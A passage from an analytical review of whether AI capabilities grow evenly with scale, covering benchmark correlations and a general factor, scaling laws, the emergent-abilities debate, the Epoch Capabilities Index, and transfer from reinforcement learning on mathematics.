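With all five benchmarks, the share dropped from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. Krakauer attributes this to specialisation. In 2023 the developers all trained larger models on more data, but later some concentrated on long chains of reasoning and others on code or tools.

The 64% in the last row is too uncertain to count as evidence because it comes from only four models. In Krakauer's own parallel analysis, random scores for seven models on four tests reach 64% about one time in twenty, and they would do so more often with four models.

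The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on 15 models. A single correlation of 0.90 across eight models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.98, which includes the 0.73 found in the following period. When Krakauer added models one at a time instead of separating the periods, the first component on four benchmarks always explained more than 90% of the variance. Parallel analysis did not support a second factor in any group large enough to test.

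Even a real fall would not necessarily mean that models are specialising. Once most models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences between them are small and partly noise, so the test correlates less with others. Spearman's law of diminishing returns would predict the same pattern. The 79.4% that Zhu found in 2026 gives no sign of a continuing collapse, although mixing models of different ages in the sample raises the figure.

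Some numbers in Krakauer's paper are inconsistent. The abstract describes a fall from 90% to 77%, but the 90% is for all 19 models and the 77% is for a single period. The comparable fall is from 92% to 77%. The text also reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, which can form only 15 pairs. Eight benchmarks would form 28 pairs, and the paper lists eight elsewhere. It also reports that 42% of the cells in the data are filled, but 246 of 546 is 45%. None of these slips changes the results in the table.

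### Size and release date

Test scores could correlate across models even if the tests measured no common ability. Suppose developers improve mathematics and law every year through completely separate work. Newer models will be better at both, so the two scores will correlate.

The effect can be large. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% of the variance in school mathematics scores and 72% in graduate-level science scores. If nothing else connected these two tests, they would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58.

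Researchers can subtract the score that a model's release date predicts and correlate what is left across tests. This lowered Krakauer's average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first of three factors fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the common variance. So a model that is unusually good for its date on one test still tends to be unusually good on others.

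Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for the number of parameters. The average correlation between 19 reasoning and language tasks dropped from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for size. His preferred analysis, which takes size into account, replaced a factor that had explained 72% of the shared variance with three that explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

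This second result is weaker than it looks, because the preferred analysis also rescaled the scores to stretch differences near the top and bottom of each test. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, he got almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The drop in the average correlation doesn't depend on the rescaling and is better evidence that size matters.

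These adjustments may also remove too much. Developers have scaled up their models over the years, so part of the trend over time is the effect the premise predicts. The correlations that remain could arise just because richer developers put more work into everything.

Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, each ability needs separate work, and developers improve them all because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

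Scaling would improve a savant's neglected abilities in the deep world, but in the contingent world they would stay weak until a developer worked on them.

### The choice of benchmarks

A general factor covers only the abilities that the tests measure, and most benchmarks are written questions with easily checked answers. Zhu excluded the only benchmark with images from the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it. If the tests all require similar skills, their scores will correlate even if those skills don't extend to anything else.

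Krakauer's data show how much one test can matter. When he added a sixth benchmark, a harder test of general knowledge, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 62%. The new test hardly correlated with programming (0.04). But only nine models had taken all six tests, so the smaller sample may explain part of the change.

Haznitrama and colleagues went beyond the usual benchmarks by giving ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. One was Raven's matrices, in which the solver picks the figure that completes a three-by-three pattern. The models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09), but correlated strongly (0.87, in six models) with their scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test built from visual puzzles.

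The models seemed to have trouble with the images themselves. In a task that involved searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when a text description was added. People, by contrast, did better with pictures on Raven's matrices, averaging 81%, compared with about 44% on a version made of symbols.

Visual reasoning may therefore lie partly outside the general factor. But the correlation of 0.09 was measured on at most ten models, so the true correlation could be nearly 0.7. The average score across all three neuropsychological tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard benchmarks, so most of what Haznitrama and colleagues measured followed the general pattern.

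### A general factor among savants

Even a perfect general factor would not guarantee an even profile. Imagine five models, each larger than the last, with these scores in human standard deviations above or below the human average:

| Model | Mathematics | Clock reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | −2.75 | 3.75 |
| C | 2 | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 3 | −2.25 | 5.25 |
| E | 4 | −2 | 6 |

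The correlation between mathematics and clock reading is exactly 1, so every model that is better at one is also better at the other, and the first principal component explains all of the variance. But the gap doubles from 3 to 6, and model E is a clear savant.

The correlation doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the human scale. Converting the scores into z-scores relative to the other models turns both columns into the same five numbers: −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. This conversion removes the information that the models are bad at reading clocks and improve at it only a quarter as fast.

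A group of models can also have no general factor and no savant profiles. For example, five models could all score within half a standard deviation of the human average on both tests, with no relation between their rankings on the two tests.

The first premise can therefore be true even if scaling makes a system more uneven. The evidence supports a limited form of the premise, since models that do better on one text benchmark usually do better on others. But for a system to become more even, the abilities furthest behind people's would also have to improve fastest relative to people's, and correlations between benchmark scores across models cannot show whether this happens.

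### People and models on four axes

In late summer 2026, an extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index added people to its comparison of models. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking of people and models can match both results.

The extended index gives each model and each group of people four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. The expected score on a benchmark is

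p = c + (1 − c) · S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

Here c is the score from guessing, b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and the weights a₁ to a₄ express how much it depends on each ability. S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The developers of the index named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- *Fluid intelligence* reflects abstract visual puzzles. The best models are probably above the average person but below experts.
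- *Scientific knowledge and reasoning* reflects difficult science and mathematics questions. The best models are above every human group, including committees of experts, though the developers think this has more to do with breadth of recall than with doing science.
- *Agentic capabilities* reflects long tasks such as software projects. The best models are at about the level of a skilled generalist.
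- *Legacy question answering* reflects older tests. Nobody has run the most typical of these on the newest models, so a comparison with people means little.

By these estimates, the best models are very uneven but are not well below the average person on any axis. That conclusion is fragile because only 6% of the possible scores were available and the calculation needed extra assumptions to reach a stable answer. These included that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that a new release is probably better than its predecessor. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were below the average person in fluid intelligence.

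The formula also adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one, but savants typically fail on tasks where it can't. The developers tried a version in which a task requires all of its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. Four broad axes, like a single one, can also hide a narrow weakness such as an inability to read clocks.

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. Among models alone, Zhu found only a small gain from extra factors. Part of this difference probably comes from including people, whose strengths and weaknesses differ from those the models share.

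### The dispute over a single scale

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. But there are many goals and environments, and no correct way to divide them into types or decide how much each should count. Equally reasonable formulas might therefore give the same system very different intelligence scores.

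Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the usual tests make this worse. IQ tests may indicate broader abilities in people because those abilities are correlated in people. Language models now score above the human average on such tests, but nobody concludes from this that they can do everything an average person can. They conclude that we can't tell whether a system has general intelligence from an absurd mistake or from a brilliant result on one type of task.

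The best reply is that a concept can be useful without being exact. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) compares intelligence with physical strength. A champion boxer and a champion bodybuilder may each be stronger than the other in some respects, but both are stronger than a typical grandmother. "Strength" is a useful word because grip, lifting and punching power usually go together. The grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at 0.76, only slightly higher than the 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. On this account, savants are the exceptions to be expected when a correlation is below 1.

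This reply works well for comparing models with each other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly, but scores on standard benchmarks correlate strongly across models. Model E in the example above is better than model A at both mathematics and clock reading, so every reasonable weighting ranks it higher.

However, the comparison between model E and an average person, who scores 0 on both tests, depends on how much each ability counts. If the two count equally, E's average is 1 and E is more intelligent. If clock reading counts for two-thirds, they are equal, and if it counts for more, the person is ahead. The objection to a single scale is therefore strongest for the systems that people call savants, and for the question of whether such a system has reached "human level".

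Schneider rejects the common forecast that AI will first become like a person and then surpass people, because of this unevenness. To make chatbots human-like, developers would have to remove the superhuman skills they already have. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel report, she warns that anyone who waits for human-like AI as a sign that superintelligence is coming may be caught off guard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a comparison between AI development and climbing a mountain. A climber must pass the three-quarter mark to reach the summit, whichever path they take. If the comparison held, an AI would have to pass through a human level of overall intelligence, even if its pattern of abilities was never human. They object that without a single scale of intelligence, there is no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

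Another version of the answer doesn't depend on an overall score. A superintelligence exceeds people in virtually every domain, so its weakest important abilities must rise past the human level. If they rise gradually, the system will at some point be at least as good as people at nearly everything but greatly superior at only some things. Schneider is right that such a system would not resemble a person, and its strengths could be enormous by then. If the trend from model A to model E continued, the system's ability to read clocks would reach the human average only when its mathematical ability was 12 standard deviations above the human average.

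## Does ability rise gradually with scale?

An uneven system will eventually pass the human level in its weakest abilities if those abilities keep rising. An ability that stays flat, jumps or declines is much harder to forecast. The second premise of the argument for even growth rules out these patterns by assuming that ability rises gradually with scale. Researchers have confirmed that training loss falls fairly gradually with scale, but scores on tasks follow the loss only loosely.

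### Scaling laws for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They found that the loss falls along a power law, which means that multiplying a model's size by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. When neither data nor compute is the bottleneck, the loss L of a model with N parameters is

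L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameter count N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The loss falls by about 5% whether a model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. The loss follows similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. By these formulas, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters or a million times as much compute.

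The gains also carried over to other kinds of text. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher than on text like the training data, but the gap stayed roughly constant, so the loss on both fell at about the same rate.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of size and data. They fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

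L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

The two groups disagreed about how to spend a larger budget. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Their formula gives these losses for the two models:

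| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total, including the constant 1.69 | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla did turn out to be the better model, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later researchers reproduced the result. The survey stresses that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so it can make sense to train them for longer. Meta, for example, trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

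Forecasting far beyond the existing data is harder than fitting a curve to it. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) refitted the Chinchilla formula to the original data. It fit the full set of runs well, but was less accurate when they fitted it only to runs with less compute and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much. Their own formula, which also accounts for how many examples a model processes between adjustments, worked for predicting runs with up to 1,000 times as much compute. They tested it on models with at most two billion parameters.

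None of these formulas predicts performance on a particular task. The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is less than 3%, but their test scores differed by more, and very unevenly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the average score rose from 60.0% for Gopher to 67.6% for Chinchilla. The score in conceptual physics rose by 17.8 points, while the score in machine learning stayed the same and the score in college mathematics fell by 5 points. Chinchilla was better in 51 subjects, equal in two and worse in four.

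The four declines were only 2.4 to 5 points, so chance may explain some of them, and the two models also differed in some details of their training. But Chinchilla scored lower on these four tasks even though it had a lower loss on every type of text in The Pile, a standard collection that includes legal opinions, program code and film subtitles.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) documented tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) responded that the jumps may come from how researchers score the answers.

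Suppose the answer to a problem is ten tokens long, and a test gives credit only if all ten are correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Correct tokens out of ten, on average | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

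The largest per-token improvement, from 0.5 to 0.8, raises the all-or-nothing score by only 11 points, while the improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it by about 55. A researcher who looked only at the last column would see an ability appear from almost nothing, even though the middle column shows steady progress.

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that solves 0.1% of problems has an 82% chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test, so a researcher would probably conclude that it lacks the ability completely.

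Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 24% and each of the three others slightly more than 25% will choose wrongly. If further training raises the correct option to 26%, the model will choose correctly, although its probabilities have hardly changed. The score on a whole test will jump only if many questions cross this threshold at about the same scale.

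The critique is strongest for tasks with long exact answers, such as sums with many digits, when a score with partial credit rises smoothly. But the jump can still matter to users. Someone making a payment can't use an account number with only nine of its ten digits correct, so for that person the ability does appear late and quickly.

An all-or-nothing score can also make an even ability look uneven. A model with 99% accuracy per token gets 90% of ten-token answers right, but only 37% of hundred-token answers. It would look weak at tasks that require long, flawless answers, even though it is equally accurate on every token.

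Changing the scoring rule does not remove every jump in performance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) accept that it removes some, but they cite later work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". The way per-token accuracy combines into a score for the whole answer also cannot explain why larger models do worse on some tasks, because if accuracy per token only rises, the score for the whole answer rises too.

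### Smooth curves made of steps

Even a smooth loss curve could consist of many separate jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that networks learn pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, that are each either fully learned or not learned at all. A quantum might be a fact or the rule for continuing a numbered list. In this model, networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first.

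They also assume that these frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). Suppose the loss on a prediction is b before the network has learned the necessary quantum and a afterwards. If the network knows the n most common quanta, it still has the higher loss on every prediction that needs a rarer one. The total share of those predictions shrinks roughly as n^−α, so the average loss is

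L(n) ≈ a + c · (b − a) · n^−α

where c is a constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss follows a power law in size with the exponent α. Each quantum also needs a minimum number of training examples, which leads to a power law in data with the exponent α/(α + 1).

The relation between the two exponents allows a rough check of the model. From the exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured for size, the model predicts 0.25 for data, fairly close to the 0.28 they found. From the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for size, it predicts 0.071, a poor match for the 0.095 they found.

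Michaud and colleagues then built a task with this structure. A small network receives a string of 100 random zeros and ones and a label indicating which of 500 problems to solve. For each problem, the network must determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. Some problems come up far more often than others. As the researchers added neurons or data, the average loss fell along a power law, but the loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped steeply. An all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot explain these steep drops, because they appear in the loss itself.

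The pattern was less clear in real language models. The researchers measured the loss on about ten million tokens for seven models from the Pythia family, the largest with 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several. This fits the theory if most predictions depend on many quanta, but it also fits learning that is gradual throughout. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise. The later paper *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a theory in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, which would make the steps less sharp.

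If the quantization model is roughly right, it could explain savant profiles. The order in which a network learns skills depends on how often they help predict text, which may have little to do with how hard people find them. People seldom write down what everyone knows, such as that a car has to be at the repair shop to be repaired there. The exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured in the Pythia models implies that a network needs about eight times as many parameters to learn a skill that is useful a tenth as often. An ability that is trivial for people could therefore appear late, even though the loss fell smoothly.

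### Forecasting scores on tasks

Researchers usually forecast a task score in two steps, first predicting loss from compute and then predicting the score from loss. The second step has some support from several studies in which models with the same loss did about equally well on tasks, even if one was larger and the other had trained on more text. Lourie and colleagues cite these studies, then examine how often the score follows a simple curve that researchers could extend to larger models.

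They reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found such a curve for 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, improved abruptly, showed no trend, or fluctuated too much to show a clear curve. These were well-known tests of reading, common sense and reasoning, so the problem is not limited to specially chosen puzzles.

But the proportion depends heavily on the experiment. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them showed a different trend there. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. On a reading test called BoolQ, no trend appeared in the second study because its models were too similar in loss, but one did appear across the wider range in the first. For some of the 61% of tasks without a predictable curve, therefore, the models or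 the measurements were inadequate. Lourie and colleagues suggest that better techniques may overcome some of these difficulties.

A formula can also predict scores well on one type of task and badly on another. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fitted a curve to versions of two Llama 2 models and used it to predict the scores of five other models. No prediction for arithmetic or translation was off by more than 7 points, but in common-sense reasoning Google's small Gemma-2-2B scored 26 points higher than predicted.

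With enough models, it is easier to predict the best score that a given amount of compute can achieve than the score of any one model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they estimated the score q that 98% of models with the same pretraining compute C should not exceed:

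q(C) = y₀ + h · S(a + β · log₁₀ C)

S is again an S-shaped curve, and the data determine the other values. For example, at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of pretraining, the curve reaches 83% on a test of following instructions and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next, usually about three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. At most 4% of the new models therefore scored above the curve on those benchmarks, compared with the intended 2%. This test doesn't measure how far above the curve they scored.

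The test was also quite easy in two respects. The average error in this share across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, but a flat line that ignored compute had an error of only 3.6 points. The researchers also limited the comparison to amounts of compute that the earlier models had covered. The results show that the relation between compute and attainable scores was fairly stable over time, but not that it extends to much larger models. In a further check on about 2,400 other models released up to March 2026, most curves still held as upper limits.

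Mathematics was the main exception. Scores on difficult competition problems kept rising above the earlier curve, especially among models with a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, it rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge. Model size cannot explain either gain because it was held constant. Better training methods, including reinforcement learning, probably account for much of the difference.

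Ability may grow more evenly from scale alone. Zhang and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the six benchmarks, and only the first of the three largest components rose clearly with pretraining compute. Scaling up pretraining thus seems to raise something the benchmarks share, while other differences between models depend on other choices.

### Tasks that stay flat or get worse

In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) reports that scaling did not improve accuracy on mathematics questions from MMLU. He tested OPT and Pythia models with up to 30 billion parameters. Loss on these questions fell by 31% from the smallest OPT model to the largest, but accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%. On plain arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

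The falling loss does not support Marín's conclusion that the models learned to give wrong answers confidently. If he measured the loss on the correct answers, as his formula suggests, a lower loss means the models gave those answers a higher probability. A drop in loss from 3.1 to 2.1 corresponds to a rise in probability from about 4.5% to 12%. Accuracy can stay flat during such a rise if a wrong option remains more probable. It might then jump at a larger scale, so flat accuracy near chance could also be the early part of an emergent ability.

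The evidence for a ceiling is weak. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024, on models that were already old, with 250 questions per task. A score of 20% on 250 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is barely distinguishable from the 25% that guessing would give. In a second experiment, two of the same OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU. Those scores are hard to reconcile with the main result, but they are consistent with a test of only 16 questions.

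Chinchilla, which has the same general design, had already scored 31% to 32% on the three MMLU subjects Marín used. The scores Zhang and colleagues found for 13-billion-parameter models also show that mathematics has no general ceiling at this level. At most, Marín documented a plateau in two old families of models. Such a plateau still shows that the loss on a task can fall considerably without a visible gain in the score.

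Inverse scaling is a decline in performance as models get larger. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) named it and collected examples in *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better*. It can happen when a larger model gets better at something that leads it to the wrong answer. Suppose a user asks for a well-known proverb with a different last word. A small model that doesn't know the proverb may follow the instruction. A larger model knows the proverb and completes it in the usual way. An even larger one may know the proverb and still follow the instruction, so performance falls and then rises again, which researchers call U-shaped scaling.

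Results on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, show how such a trend can reverse. An earlier study had found that larger models were generally less truthful, perhaps because they had learned more of people's false beliefs. But with no examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher scored 29.5%. Hoffmann and colleagues took this as a sign that modelling the training text better can be enough to improve truthfulness. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher and had trained on more data, so the comparison does not show that increasing size alone would have reversed the trend.

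Inverse and U-shaped scaling are a problem for the second premise even when the decline is temporary. A developer who sees only the falling part of the curve would expect a larger model to do worse, and one who sees only the rising part would miss an intermediate model's weakness. The model's abilities also become more uneven while performance on one task falls and performance on most others improves.

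### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because good models eventually score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. By June 2026, Epoch AI was combining 41 benchmarks in this way. The index rests on the general factor in benchmark scores, and it estimates a model's level θ from a formula of the following kind:

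expected score = S(k · (θ − d))

Each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness k. Few models have taken every test, but many pairs of benchmarks have been taken by some of the same models, and comparing those models' results shows which benchmark is harder. A model needs at least four results to receive a score. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, but a gain of ten points should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

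The scores of four leading OpenAI models show how far the frontier has moved since 2023. The first two come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the last from its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026):

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Progress in AI capabilities sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate was about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

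This is good evidence of gradual growth at the frontier, but only indirect evidence for the second premise. The index follows the best models over time, and newer models differ from older ones in training methods as well as scale. The pace of progress could therefore stay constant even if the return on additional compute changed.

An index can also rise steadily while its components grow very unevenly. If a simpler index averaged two abilities, and mathematics gained 28 points a year while planning gained nothing, the index would rise by 14 points a year and the gap between the two abilities would grow by 28. Sudden jumps can be hidden in the same way. If an index averaged five abilities, and a different one jumped by 70 points each year while the other four stayed flat, the index would still rise by a steady 14 points a year.

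Epoch AI's actual index is more complicated than an average, but it can also hide a severe weakness, because it gives more weight to benchmarks that distinguish well between models. A benchmark on which every model scores close to zero barely distinguishes between them. On the S-shaped curve, a small rise in θ raises a score of 50% about 13 times as much as a score of 2%. A task that nearly all models fail therefore has little influence on the index, even if nearly all people can do it.

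Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160, so mathematics is one of its relative strengths. But these indices, like the general one, compare models only with one another, so they cannot reveal a weakness that all models share.

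## Does training spread gains beyond what it rewards?

The third premise of the argument for even growth is that training a system on tasks that can be checked automatically, mainly mathematics and code, also improves its performance on tasks that can't be. Researchers call this transfer.

### Skill and the ability to acquire skills

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, rather than skill at a particular task. Suppose two systems each win 80% of their games at a new board game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. Testing them on the game would not reveal this difference. If the rules change, the system that needed ten games will probably recover quickly, while the other may need millions more.

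Heavy training on one domain can therefore make a model more skilled in that domain without making it better at learning new skills. A model that has practised every common type of competition problem may have learned a method for each type. It will score very well in competitions, but it may need as many examples as before to learn an unfamiliar card game.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test what a system can do without specific practice. A representative of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, defined intelligence as doing things outside one's training in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. The representative described passing graduate exams without this ability as "spiky intelligence". ARC Prize also uses a practical criterion, under which AGI exists once nobody can find problems that people can solve and AI cannot, so a single savant-like weakness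 would rule out AGI.

### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

In a typical version of the method, training repeats five steps:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several answers to it, often eight, each with its own chain of reasoning.
2. A program called the verifier compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs tests on the code, and gives a reward r of 1 or 0.
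3. The training algorithm calculates how much better each answer did than the others in its group. The widely used algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.
5. The updated model writes new answers, to this problem or others.

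If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance of getting at least one of eight answers right. So the method works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

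Mathematics and code suit this procedure because answer keys and software tests already exist, and a computer can easily apply them millions of times. Code has the further advantage that a wrong program rarely passes all its tests by luck, whereas in mathematics the verifier rewards a correct final answer even when the reasoning is wrong.

Andrej Karpathy attributes much of AI's uneven progress to how easily different tasks can be checked. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he argued in an essay that the more verifiable a job is, the easier it is to automate with AI. In 2026 he used this argument to explain why people disagree about how good AI is. He wrote that OpenAI's free voice mode "will fumble the dumbest questions in your Instagram's reels", while its best coding model can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base.

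Those are two different products, and Karpathy called the voice mode "slightly orphaned", so the contrast does not show that one system is uneven. His argument also doesn't explain some failures, such as those on the question of whether to walk or drive to a repair shop. That question has a checkable answer, and a developer could easily include others like it in training. Verifiability explains which tasks developers can train a model on, but only experiments can show how far the gains spread.

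### Experiments on transfer

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 public models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other fields. Models trained with reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

To test this directly, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions by a larger model and the other received rewards for correct answers. These are the average scores on four tests of each type:

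| Type of test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, code, planning) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning (conversation, instructions, facts) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

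Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the average score in both other categories, though one test accounts for much of the transfer to other reasoning. The score on ACPBench, a planning test, rose from 10.7 to 65.4, while scores on the other three reasoning tests rose by an average of 9.5 points. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics, which gives about 80%, or about 15% without the planning test.

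A score as low as 10.7 may also reflect badly formatted answers. A model fresh from pretraining often doesn't format its answers the way a scoring program expects. Any kind of reinforcement learning can correct this, and the higher score then looks like transfer.

The problem is easier to see in the results of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*. They trained the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains and tested it on all four. The logic problems involve characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The gains are in percentage points:

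| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model's mathematics improved whatever it practised, but its logic and puzzle-solving improved mainly when it trained on those tasks. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining had included a lot of mathematics and few such puzzles, so almost any practice could activate the mathematics the model had already learned.

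Some of the transfer to science probably came from a change in how the model presented its answers. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score 25% on average. The model started at about 10% and reached only 19.6% after training on mathematics, still below the score expected from guessing. In a different experiment, the same model without this training scored 43.4% on a version of GPQA and 71.6% on the mathematics test. Yang and colleagues recorded starting scores of about 40% on that mathematics test.

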